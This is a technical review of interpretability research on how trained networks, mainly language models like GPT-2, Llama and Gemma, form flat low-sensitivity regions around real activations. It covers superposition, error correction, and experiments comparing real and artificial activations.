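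With 512 features, the volume factor is hard to interpret as a measure of sharpness. It is the product of 512 singular values, so raising each of them by half a percent multiplies it by about 13. Stretching only one direction by a factor of 13 has the same effect. Only this single-direction stretch would make a sharp boundary, and only if the path ran along that direction. The Jacobian peaks in GPT-2 Large have a similar weakness.

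A network can learn to magnify the areas near class boundaries without training on labels. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained a ResNet with Barlow Twins, a method that learns features from unlabelled images, and then fitted a simple classifier to the features. The network had already magnified the areas near this classifier's boundaries. With SimCLR, another label-free method, they saw no clear pattern. They suspect that SimCLR's normalization of the features makes ordinary distances in that space a poor measure. Another possibility is that only some kinds of training produce the effect.

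A version of this work came out in 2026 under a new title, *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues). Finlayson and colleagues cite it, together with Shinkle and Heimersheim, as evidence that language models expand the regions between tokens. But the work concerns image classifiers and small artificial tasks, so it supports that claim only by analogy.

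Finlayson and colleagues provide closer evidence themselves. They took six sets of three real activations from OLMo 3 7B. For each set, they mapped how much layers 16 to 21 enlarge each small patch of a sphere that passes through the directions of all three activations. This is the same volume factor, measured on a surface within activation space. Expansion is low around the activations and higher in the zones between them. But the activations had no class labels, so the maps do not show what these zones separate.

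### What cross-entropy rewards

Researchers had noticed low sensitivity near training data before these magnification maps. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak and colleagues (2018) measured the norm of image classifiers' input-output Jacobian and found that it varied drastically with distance from the training data. The norm was also related to the cross-entropy loss, even for individual test images.

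Some of that relationship is built in when the output is a probability. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. With two classes and a logit gap g in favour of the correct one, it is ln(1 + e⁻ᵍ). The softmax's slope depends on the same gap:

| Logit gap | Cross-entropy loss | Slope of the softmax |
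|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

For confident, correct predictions, both quantities are close to e⁻ᵍ, so reducing the loss also makes the probabilities less sensitive to the logits.

Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero while the gap between the correct class's logit and the others is finite. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, doubling all its logits reduces the loss without changing any prediction. Further training therefore keeps increasing the logits and saturates the softmax more, which would explain the saturated ballot readers.

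The push gets weaker as the gap grows. If training adjusted the gap directly, at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, reaching a gap of 10 would take about 145 times as long as reaching 5. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, can stop the gap from growing.

Cross-entropy also encourages a kind of flatness that does not involve the softmax, which Papyan, Han and Donoho named neural collapse in 2020. When training continues after a network has stopped making errors on its training images, the features of images from the same class in the last hidden layer converge towards a single point. Two photographs of different horses can then have almost the same features, even if they differ in nearly every pixel.

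The shape of the loss helps explain this. Suppose two horse images have logit gaps of 2 and 8, which gives an average loss of 0.064. If both gaps were 5, the average gap would be the same but the average loss would be only 0.0067, because the loss falls steeply at small gaps and hardly at all at large ones. When something limits the size of the weights and features, the network can therefore lower its loss by treating images of a class alike. Differences that don't help separate the classes also use up some of the features' limited length.

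Neural collapse is a learned form of insensitivity, and the final softmax adds a built-in one. But collapse describes the features of the images themselves, not the space between them. Two images of horses can have the same features even if the features move far away and back along the path between them. The lack of expansion among images of one class in the ResNet-34 is therefore useful additional evidence.

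Language models also train on cross-entropy, but the same context can have several reasonable continuations. If one token follows a context 60% of the time and another follows it 40% of the time, the average loss is lowest when their logits differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. This limits how far training pushes the final softmax into saturation, except where the context almost completely determines the next token. The limit is consistent with the small prediction margins that Mabrok measured.

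### The same architecture with different training

If training creates these regions, changing how a network is trained should change them, even when its components stay the same. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples.

The experiment used 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class. For each image, the search found the shortest change that caused a wrong prediction, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The experiment also tested random combinations of these directions. The distance to the boundary increased slowly and smoothly as directions were added, so the boundary is close to an image in a whole subspace, not just along one or two lines.

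A network can therefore have a low volume factor around an image that is close to a class boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so 50 directions are under 2% of the total. If the network responded weakly in the remaining directions, the volume factor would be low even though an attacker could easily change the prediction.

Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and made it less curved. The abstract could be read to mean that the distance shrank, but Paiton and colleagues report an increase in their discussion. They conclude that the training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

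Their evidence for the effect of training is good because it compares otherwise identical architectures. The claim about architecture is less general because the main comparison involves two ResNets, which share residual connections and the same basic sequence of operations. It does not test what would happen without GELU-like thresholds, or with attention. They also measured where the predicted class changes, but not how flat the output is on either side of that change.

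The training images matter as well as the method. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues slightly shifted the training images of convolutional networks and measured how the decision boundaries changed. The networks were highly invariant to features that did not help tell the classes apart. Boundaries existed only where features in the training data supported them, and small changes to the images in one direction could suddenly make a network insensitive in others. The formulas of ReLU and softmax were the same throughout, so the data must have determined which directions became flat.

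### Nine, ten and a change of spelling

The form of the input may also create boundaries. For example, 9 is as close to 10 as it is to 8, but 10 has an extra digit. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether language models place numbers further apart when their digit counts differ.

Psychologists call a similar effect in people categorical perception. When speech sounds vary in even steps from one consonant to another, listeners distinguish two sounds more easily if they fall on opposite sides of the boundary between the consonants. Cacioli reports that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal showed in 2022 that neural networks trained to classify should develop the same geometry in their deep layers. Their theory predicts that Fisher information, which measures how well a noisy response reveals a small change in the input, peaks at category boundaries.

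If each feature carries independent noise of variance σ², the Fisher information is JᵀJ/σ², where JᵀJ is the same matrix that gives the volume factor for magnification. A small error can change the class near a boundary but does no harm deep inside a class, so a classifier benefits from high precision near boundaries.

Cacioli used six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters and put numbers into short sentences such as "Approximately 12 cases were observed". The numbers ran from 4 to 20 for the boundary at 10 and from 70 to 130 for the boundary at 100. For each number and layer, Cacioli averaged the activations over four sentences, then computed the distances between these averages for all pairs of numbers.

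Two formulas then competed to predict the order of these distances. The first used only the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The second added a fixed amount, 1, when the two numbers had different digit counts. The second did better in every layer of the middle range that Cacioli had chosen for the main test, in all six models. The table shows the average gain in rank correlation:

| Model | Boundary at 10 | Boundary at 100 | Control at 150 |
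|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.032 | 0.305 | 0.016 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.042 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.012 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | 0.012 |

The controls put an imaginary boundary at 15 or 150, where the digit count stays the same. At 15, the added amount made the predictions worse in all six models. At 150 it helped slightly, and for the instruction-tuned Llama the gain was nearly as large as at the real boundary of 10. The correlations alone are therefore weak evidence for a boundary at 10 in Llama. The larger gains at 100 also do not show that the jump there is larger, because the formula without the added amount left more room for improvement around 100. In its best layers, it reached correlations of only 0.14 to 0.44 there, compared with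 0.60 to 0.93 around 10.

A simpler measurement supports the boundary at 10. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between other neighbouring numbers. At 15 the ratio was close to 1.

Cacioli concludes that the input format is enough to create the effect. In most of the models, a number gets an extra token when it gains a digit, and the layers could pass this difference on. But Llama has single tokens for "9" and "10", and a model receives only a token's identity, not its characters, so the input contains no information about how many digits the number has. Llama must have learned the difference from the way people use these numbers in text. Its boundary therefore cannot be built in, even though it falls where the spelling changes.

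Testing an untrained copy of each model would help separate the two explanations. In an untrained Llama, every number has an unrelated random embedding, so 10 should be no further from 9 than 8 is. In the other models, the extra token in 10 might create a gap even before training. To separate the effects of spelling and usage, an experimenter could compare "9" and "10" with "09" and "10", which have equal length, or with "nine" and "ten".

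The controls provide little evidence that the boundary reflects meaning. For temperatures, Cacioli looked for a similar jump at about 22°C, between cold and hot, and found none. But people disagree on where hot begins, and the temperatures ran from −20 to 100, so changes in sign and digit count could have hidden a weak effect. In another control, invented words such as "glorp" replaced the numbers. When the prompt explained their order, the gain at the corresponding position was only 0.004 to 0.017. All six models showed the larger distances, but only Gemma and Qwen could sort the numbers by digit count when asked, and Qwen put the dividing line slightly too high.

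The activations for 9 and 10 lie far apart, but this doesn't show whether the output stays constant over most of the way between them, as it would if there were flat regions. Cacioli pushed Llama's activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers and measured how much this changed the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger. The change was 0.62 logits at layer 5 but only 0.02 at layer 16, where digit count affected the distances more.

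The weak response at layer 16 could mean that later layers suppress the push. It could also reflect the size of the push, which depended on the weights of a separately fitted classifier and not on the length of the activations. Interpolating from 9 to 10 and from 8 to 9, and measuring the output at every step, would show whether the change in spelling also makes a sharp boundary.

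## Real and random activations in the same network

Networks trained differently differ in many weights at once, so it can be hard to tell from comparing them what made a region flat. An experimenter can avoid this problem by using one trained network, pushing a real activation and a random one by the same amount, and measuring how far the output moves in each case.

Both runs use the same weights and the same formulas for layer normalization, both softmaxes and the GELU units. If the output responds less around real activations than around random ones, the formulas alone cannot explain the difference. They may still flatten the response, for example if some attention heads are saturated at real activations but not at random ones. But whether saturation occurs at the activations ordinary text produces depends on the weights.

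Activation length is an exception. Layer normalization divides a small change by the activation's standard deviation, so a long activation responds less than a short one in any network, trained or not. A fair comparison therefore needs random activations about as long as real ones.

### A rotation by 40 degrees

Heimersheim and Mendel compared real and random activations as starting points in GPT-2 small. They used ten-token passages from OpenWebText and changed only the last token's activation, at the input of the second layer. They drew the random activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones. They then rotated each starting point towards another random vector, keeping its length constant, and recorded the KL divergence from the starting output.

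When the rotation started from a real activation, the KL divergence barely changed until about 40°, but it rose immediately when the rotation started from a random one. The real starting points apparently came from unrelated passages. If so, they fit the nine earlier tokens no better than the random ones did.

In a random direction, the flat stretch of 40° is about as long as the distance between two real activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) continued this work in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They report that activations at this layer have a typical length of 56 and that two real ones are about 40 apart on average. Rotating a vector of length 56 by 40° moves it by 2 · 56 · sin 20°, or about 38.

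The KL divergence exaggerates the flatness, though. Giglemiani and colleagues also perturbed activations in a straight line right before the unembedding, with no layers left to process them, and the KL curve still looked like a step. For their main results they used the L² distance after the last layer. Those curves rise linearly from the start, with a slope that varies from case to case, and then jump. The contrast between real and random starting points also appears in L² distance, but the later layers are probably not completely insensitive over the whole 40°.

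The experiment was also small, covering one old model and reporting its results as example curves. Heimersheim later described the code as the product of a research sprint. Random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones have the same average squared length, but individual random activations can still be longer or shorter than real ones.

### What correct behaviour predicts

Heimersheim and Mendel tested a prediction about superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its activations have coordinates. The feature directions must then overlap, so each active feature adds a little noise to many others, and the network must somehow suppress that noise. Flat regions around real activations would be a sign of this suppression.

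Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the theoretical paper behind this prediction with Mendel, objected in the comments that much weaker assumptions lead to the same results. Suppose a model sees five worked examples before it answers a multiple-choice question. Different examples would change the activation slightly but not the right answer, so a model that answers correctly cannot react strongly to such changes. Training never required consistency around activations that no text produces, so there is no reason to expect flatness there. This argument does not depend on superposition.

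Heimersheim agreed that the experiment could not show whether a network uses superposition. He replied that Chan's argument does not explain how the model manages to be insensitive, and went through some possible mechanisms:

- The activations and probabilities might change while the answer stays the same, because the leading token started far ahead. Heimersheim doubted that the KL divergence would then stay flat. He dismissed this too quickly, since a confident prediction does flatten a KL curve, but confidence cannot flatten the L² distance.
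- The final conversion into probabilities might hide the change, which his test at layer 12 made less likely.
- An early change might cause a smaller change in later layers when the activation is a real one. He considered this the most probable, and mentioned thresholds that ReLU units have to pass as one way it could happen.

Chan explains why training would favour weights that ignore small variations, and Heimersheim asks how those weights do it. The two ideas are compatible, and in both the flat regions are learned, even if thresholds are the mechanism.

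Chan's argument explains the size of the flat regions less well. Changing the worked examples may shift an activation slightly, but no text rotates it by 40° in a random direction, so correct behaviour on text does not require flatness that far out. Perhaps a network that learns to suppress the variations in its training data also suppresses most others, because that is easier than singling out each training variation, but this explanation would need its own evidence.

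### Activations assembled from features

Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations that resemble real ones more closely than samples from a normal distribution do. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a latent, is meant to stand for one concept. Real activations in GPT-2 small had about 21 active latents on average, and the strongest accounted for about half of the total strength.

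The random activations came in two main types. Sparsity-matched activations replace each latent in a real activation with another that is active about equally often, and keep the original strengths. Structured activations also preserve some of the geometry, because each replacement makes about the same angle with the new strongest latent as the original latent made with the old one.

They first pushed a real activation in a straight line towards each of these activations and recorded where along the line the output changed fastest. Then they started from these activations, pushed them towards random activations, and recorded how far they had to push before the output had moved by an L² distance of 20. Each condition had 1,000 runs.

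| Kind of activation | As a target: length of push at the steepest rise | As a starting point: how long the output stays close |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 20.6 | longest |
| Structured | 21.7 | shorter, about like random |
| Sparsity-matched | 24.8 | shortest |
| Random, matched mean and covariance | 26.2 | shorter, about like structured |

Structured activations work almost as well as real ones when used as targets. This is partly because they lie closer to the starting activation than sparsity-matched ones do. When every path had the same number of steps regardless of its length, structured and sparsity-matched activations gave much more similar results.

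The structured activations have no advantage over random ones as starting points. The autoencoder doesn't cause this, because when Giglemiani and colleagues used its reconstructions of real activations, these also had flat regions. A sum of latents can therefore lie in a flat region, but it seems to matter which latents occur together and at what angles. GELU and softmax have the same formulas for every combination, so if the combinations that occur in text are more likely to lie in flat regions, that has to come from the weights.

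Differences in length between the activations could weaken this conclusion. The recipes match the strengths of the latents but do not fully reproduce the angles between them, so the sums may be longer or shorter than real activations. The steps had a fixed size of 0.5, and the same small step turns an activation about 25% further if it is 20% shorter. Rotating all four kinds of activation by the same angle would remove this doubt.

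The flat regions around artificial activations are less pronounced according to the paper's abstract, but absent according to its list of contributions. The abstract's wording fits the results better, including for random activations, whose flat stretches are shorter than those of real activations but not necessarily absent.

The threshold of 20 could also help distinguish cancellation from stretching. If the later layers added the same vectors all along the path, the output would move exactly as far as the push and reach 20 at step 40. If the output takes longer from some starting point, the later layers must be cancelling part of the change there. Giglemiani and colleagues compare the kinds of activation with one another but not with this baseline.

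### Directions that contain the starting point

Heimersheim and Mendel's other result has held up less well. They found that pushing an activation towards another real activation changes the output sooner than pushing it towards a random one.

Lee and Heimersheim traced the problem to how the experiment defined a direction. Each direction was the target activation minus the starting activation, so moving along it also removed part of the starting activation, which has a strong effect by itself. They repeated the measurement at about 2 million token positions in GPT-2 small with directions that left out the starting activation, using either the difference between two other real activations or the difference between two random ones. The average KL divergence was nearly the same for both. Directions drawn without regard to the covariance had a weaker effect, so using them as the baseline can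 make almost any other direction seem unusually effective.

In a summary of the work, Lee (2024) applies the criticism to the experiments on directions. The comparison of starting points is a separate experiment. It also defined directions by subtraction, but did so for both real and random starting points. The subtraction has no effect on a constant-norm path, because the rotation uses only the part of the direction perpendicular to the starting activation. The 40° result therefore does not depend on this flaw.

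The flaw may not explain all of the original result on directions either. Both kinds of direction contained the subtraction, and random targets with the right mean and covariance are on average as far from the starting point as real targets. Heimersheim and Mendel also saw the difference on constant-norm paths. A push towards a particular real activation may reach the boundary of that activation's own flat region, while a push along the difference between two unrelated activations leads to neither of them. This could make the output jump earlier only in the original experiment. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since used constant-norm rotations to re-examine directions in newer models.

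### Barriers between real activations

Finlayson and colleagues made the most thorough comparison so far, using Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They sent whole circles of activations through a block of one or more layers. One measure was norm growth, which is a vector's length after the block divided by its length before.

Real activations get moderately longer. They grow much more if they are first rotated far enough in a random direction, so each real activation lies in a basin of low growth. Vectors with random directions and realistic lengths usually fall outside the basin. Gaussian activations, which match the mean and covariance of real ones, fall inside it, as do shuffled activations, which match the distribution of each coordinate separately. Real activations often lie on a small bump of higher growth within the basin. The Gaussian and shuffled ones do not, and in many layers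 they get shorter.

Adding a block's output u to a vector x shortens x only if x·u is below −‖u‖²/2, so u must point partly opposite to x. Two unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so this is unlikely to happen by chance. The layers evidently remove part of an artificial activation. The shortening is more direct evidence of removal than a relative distance curve, although it concerns the whole activation and not a small change to it.

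Norm growth alone can distinguish real activations from artificial ones in many layers. Finlayson and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that the norm of a randomly chosen real activation grows more than that of a randomly chosen artificial one. Guessing gives 0.5. Against Gaussian activations in Llama, the AUROC was 0.85 at layer 1, 0.98 at layer 18 and only 0.56 at layer 31. The best layers reached 0.997 in OLMo and 0.965 in Qwen, but in Qwen's last layer it was no better than guessing.

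As artificial activations pass through more layers, their growth approaches that of real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction. The effect might also be partly due to each layer adding its own vector, which makes the artificial activation a shrinking share of the total. The sum would then look increasingly typical even if no layer corrected anything.

Their other measure was the speed at which the output moves along the circle. This speed is low around real activations and peaks about 90° away, but it is also low around Gaussian and shuffled activations, which was less expected. In single layers, the speed profiles of real and artificial activations did not differ significantly.

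The difference appeared when they drew a circle through two activations and sent it through several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 in Llama. Between two real activations the speed rises and falls again, forming a barrier. Between two artificial ones there is usually no barrier, as if both lay in the same wide basin. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on 128 new pairs of real activations per model, measuring how far the speed rose between the two minima and counting a shared basin as zero. The AUROC for separating real from artificial pairs was:

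| Model | Against Gaussian pairs | Against shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 0.986 |

The layers separate real activations from one another, apparently because of correlations or clusters that a normal distribution does not reproduce. Distance does not explain the barriers, because the average squared distance between two independent activations is twice the sum of the variances of their coordinates, and both kinds of artificial activation preserve those variances. The layers' formulas alone do not explain them either, because every pair passes through the same layers.

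An AUROC near 1 means that real pairs almost always have the higher barrier, but that barrier could still be low. The test also used only trained models. An untrained copy should show no difference between real and artificial pairs with the same lengths and angles, and testing one would confirm that the barriers come from training.

### Low speed without a flat start

In GPT-2 small, the output starts to change immediately around random activations, but Finlayson and colleagues find low speed around very similar activations. These are measurements of different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

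Finlayson and colleagues compare the speed at an activation with the speed elsewhere on the same circle. Heimersheim and Mendel compare how far the output moves after the same rotation from two different starting points. A random activation can lie at the bottom of a shallow basin and still respond more than a real one.

The number of layers also matters, because small differences can multiply from layer to layer, as they seem to do in the MLPs of GPT-2 Large. GPT-2 small has 11 layers after the point where Heimersheim and Mendel intervened. A 5% difference in each layer would be hard to notice in a plot of a single layer, but over 11 layers it would grow to a factor of about 1.7.

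The missing barriers could explain the shape of the random curves. If random activations share one wide basin, a path between two of them crosses no boundary, and the output changes gradually from the start. A path from a real activation stays in a flatter region for a while and then crosses a boundary. The milder result of Giglemiani and colleagues also reduces the conflict, since random activations in GPT-2 small kept some flatness when measured by L² distance.

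These explanations are plausible but untested. The models also differ in age and size, and the experiments intervened near the start of GPT-2 small but often in the middle of Llama. Researchers could find out whether any disagreement remains by looking for barriers in GPT-2 small and repeating the rotation from random starting points through most of Llama's layers.

### Regions for languages and refusals

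Barriers between random pairs of real activations do not reveal what the regions on either side represent. Along known directions, the regions can match behaviour, as they did for refusals and helpful answers. In a slice of Llama's activation space through activations from English, Chinese and Greek text, each language also had its own low-expansion region, and the English region was the largest.

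Finlayson and colleagues also used the regions to steer the model, which means adding a fixed vector to an activation to change the output, here from English to Chinese. Instead of adding the vector at one strength for all tokens, they chose a strength for each token that placed its activation at the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring region. They made this choice without looking at the output. On web text, the model's top prediction was not Chinese after 6.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. On Wikipedia text the improvement was smaller, with 10.6% compared with 11.2%.

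The regions thus contain some information about what the model will do. The 19% reduction given in the paper's introduction is the relative improvement on web text, and the figure for Wikipedia is about 6%. Some of the gain could also come from adjusting the strength to each token, so a rule that rotated every activation by the same angle would be a useful comparison.

### Displaced activations in Llama

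Another way to test whether layers pull unusual activations back is to move an activation to an arbitrary point and follow it through later layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, did this in Llama 3.1 8B. They collected activations from all 32 layers for 1,000 passages and found the two directions along which the activations varied most. They then laid a grid, typically of 10 by 10 points, over the plane spanned by these directions, and turned each point into a full activation by using average values in all other directions. They inserted these activations at layers 0, 7, 15, 23 and 31 while the model processed a single prompt, and compared their paths through later layers with the path of the undisturbed activation.

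Activations displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23, in the middle of the network, returned fairly reliably towards the normal path. Those displaced at layer 0 behaved erratically and often ended far away, and recovery was worst at layer 31. These results don't fit well with the abstract, which places the stabilizing effect in the lower layers.

The recovery in the middle layers is evidence of cancellation. If each block had added the same vector as in the undisturbed run, the displaced activation would have stayed at a constant distance from the original. The distance can shrink only if the blocks' outputs change to offset part of the displacement, as they do when artificial activations get shorter in Finlayson and colleagues' experiments.

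The variation by layer is harder to interpret. Layer 31 is the last one, and the experiment recorded only one more point after an insertion there, so the activation had almost no chance to return. Poor recovery at layer 0 might reflect the built-in scaling of layer normalization more than a lack of learned correction. Real activations are short there, and if the grid covered the same range at every layer, many displaced activations would have been far longer than normal. Layer normalization makes blocks respond to a vector's direction and not its length, so they may have added too little to bring such a long activation back.

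Fernando and Guitchounts warn that such large displacements may not show how the model responds to subtler changes. Replacing an activation with a point on the plane also erases nearly all the information that distinguished the prompt. The plane's two directions came from all layers together, so they probably reflect depth more than content. An activation that returns to the normal path is back in a typical position for its layer, but it has not necessarily recovered the information it held about the prompt.

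## Gemma-2-9B: whether flat regions follow learned feature directions

A network that corrects errors has to treat them differently from meaningful changes. One theory is that the difference depends on direction, so small changes should die out in most directions but take effect sooner along those that represent the network's features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in Google's Gemma-2-9B and five other language models by measuring where flat regions end in different directions.

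### Interference and how a layer can remove it

The theory starts from superposition, where feature directions overlap because there are more of them than coordinates. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) treats each feature as either on or off and gives it a direction. An activation is the sum of the directions of the features that are on. A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If the directions were perpendicular, the result would be exactly 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one. In superposition, every active feature adds a small error, called interference, to the readings of the others.

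Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Ball and the Box* that for random directions, the typical error is about √(k/d), where k is the number of active features and d is the number of coordinates. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 coordinates. With 20 active features, roughly the number that a sparse autoencoder found in GPT-2 small, the typical error would be 0.075. The largest error among 100,000 features would be about 0.36, nearly five times as big.

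Li and colleagues also calculate how many coordinates a layer of threshold units needs to detect which pairs of features are active together. For 100,000 features with 20 active, their formulas give between 2,900 and 4,600 coordinates, depending on how the thresholds are set and how strictly errors are counted. Gemma's width lies in this range, so interference on this scale would be a real problem. The formulas become exact only as the number of features becomes very large, and real features may not be simply on or off.

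Hänni and colleagues construct networks that detect such pairs with ReLU units, which pass some of the interference on. Over many layers the error can grow exponentially. If it doubled at every layer, an error of 0.075 would exceed 1 after four layers. They therefore insert an error-correction layer after each layer that computes something. It reads every feature and writes it as a pattern of +1s and −1s to a random set of units. Each unit then rounds its total to a whole number, using pairs of ReLUs such as

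round(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3)

This is the two-unit step with its ramp between 1/3 and 2/3. More pairs handle the other whole numbers from −2 to 2. Rounding removes all the interference at a unit as long as it is smaller than 1/3.

Such a layer has flat regions, which end sooner along a feature direction than along an even mixture of two. If an experimenter pushes an activation along the direction of an inactive feature, all of that feature's units receive the full push and begin to switch on together when it reaches 0.33. If the experimenter pushes at 45° to two such features, each receives only 71% of the push, so neither feature's units begin to switch on until the push reaches 0.47.

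Hänni and colleagues show that correction layers make deep computation in superposition possible. They do not prove that every network computing in superposition needs them, so a failed prediction would be weaker evidence against the theory than it might seem. They call the earlier GPT-2 small results "weak evidence" for error correction.

### Measuring the shape of a flat region

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took 30 five-token pieces of web text and rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. They measured the resulting L² distance in the residual stream at the second-to-last layer. The flat region ends at the smallest angle where the median distance over the 30 texts exceeds the threshold for that pair of directions.

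They then rotated towards mixtures of two directions,

d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂

with φ running from 0 to 90°. Here d₁ and d₂ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to the activation. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the angles at which the flat region ends along the two pure directions, and θ the angle for a mixture. They fitted the exponent p in

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

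The curve is a superellipse. With each direction scaled by its sensitivity, it is a circle when p is 2 and approaches a square as p grows.

Suppose that the flat region ends at 30° along both pure directions. For an even mixture, the equation becomes sin θ = 0.5 · 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which gives:

| Exponent p | Angle for the even mixture | Extra push compared with a pure direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30° | none |
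| 2.42 | 32.1° | 6% |
| 3 | 34.1° | 12% |
| towards infinity | 45° | 41% |

With an exponent of 2, only the scaled size of the push matters, not how it is split between two directions. The ideal rounding layer corresponds to an infinite exponent. An exponent below 2 would mean that a push split between two directions leaves the flat region at a smaller scaled size than a push along either direction alone.

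A network whose response is linear also gives an exponent of about 2, because the squared distance at the output is then a quadratic function of the push, whatever the weights are. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that a quadratic function in Gemma's activation space responds to at most 3,584 independent directions. It therefore cannot favour 100,000 feature directions over all their mixtures, so they look for an exponent above 2.

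### Feature candidates and controls

Nobody knows Gemma's true features, so the experiments used three kinds of candidate direction. The first kind, contrastive directions, are average differences between the activations of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 contrastive directions covered 14 concepts like wealth and tense, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. The second kind came from the 33 most active latents of a sparse autoencoder. The third came from MELBO, a method that searches without labels for directions with the largest possible effect on a later layer.

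The controls were principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), random directions, and random differences. A random difference is built like a contrastive direction, but from unrelated pairs of prompts. It is the strictest control because it keeps the correlations of real activations without representing a shared concept.

| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval of the mean | Median |
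|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result comes from 318 pairs of directions, the MELBO result from 528 and the random-difference result from 710. The contrastive and random-difference sets exclude pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.1 or more, because making two similar directions perpendicular would distort them.

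The contrastive result also appeared in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It persisted under changes to the layer, threshold, distance measure or text source. Across all these variations, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. Gradually rotating 40 contrastive pairs towards random directions steadily lowered the median exponent from about 2.4 to 2.0.

The difference is consistent but small. At the mean contrastive exponent, an even mixture needs a push only 6% longer than a pure direction. The MELBO result is the weakest of the three, since its interval barely excludes 2 and overlaps the controls' intervals. MELBO also selects directions that strongly affect the output, so it is less surprising that mixing them weakens the effect.

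An exponent slightly above 2 could come from opposing effects, even if neither direction is special. Suppose that the network responds linearly and two directions change the output in partly opposite ways, with a cosine of −0.11 between the two changes. The even mixture would again need a push 6% longer. If one direction were reversed, the effects would reinforce each other and the exponent would drop below 2, whereas the superellipse model predicts that it would stay the same. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied φ only between 0 and 90°, so they didn't test reversed directions. Opposing effects would raise the medians only if they were more common than reinforcing ones, and there's no obvious reason why they should be.

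### A toy denoiser with known features

To check the method on true features, they used a small network from *A tale of three theories* (Vaintrob, 2026). Vaintrob also worked on the superposition paper. The input is a list of 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 numbers, one for each feature. Two of them are 1 and the rest are 0, with noise of standard deviation 0.17 added to every number. The network has to restore the clean list through a hidden layer of only 1,024 units:

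y = c_out · Eᵀ tanh³(c_in · Ex)

Here E is the encoder matrix, and tanh³ is the cube of tanh.

In the toy model, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along true feature directions and fell towards 2 as the directions turned away from the features. In an example with 8,192 features, the flat region ended at a push of 4.1 to 4.3 along two features, 4.7 along their even mixture and 5.9 along random directions. Directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true features gave exponents of 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values in language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore suggest that Gemma's true features might have higher exponents than their imperfect candidate directions. They don't rely much on the toy model's exact values because it differs from a language model in depth, features and nonlinearity.

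The encoder is untrained, with fixed random entries that are mostly 0 and otherwise +1 or −1. Only the gain c_in and the output scale c_out were fitted to the task, though the share of nonzero entries was also chosen from six options. Evidently, an exponent well above 2 can arise with almost no learning.

Much of the effect follows from the shape of tanh³, which is nearly flat around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. For small inputs h, it is close to h³. If a push along one feature changes the input of n units by h, a push of the same length along an even mixture of two features changes the input of about 2n units by 0.71h. After cubing, each unit's response is 35% of what it was for the single feature, and the L² size of the whole hidden response is half as large. The mixture therefore needs a push 26% longer to produce a response of the same size, which corresponds to an exponent of 6.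 The measured exponents are lower, probably because larger pushes leave the cubic range and the features share some units.

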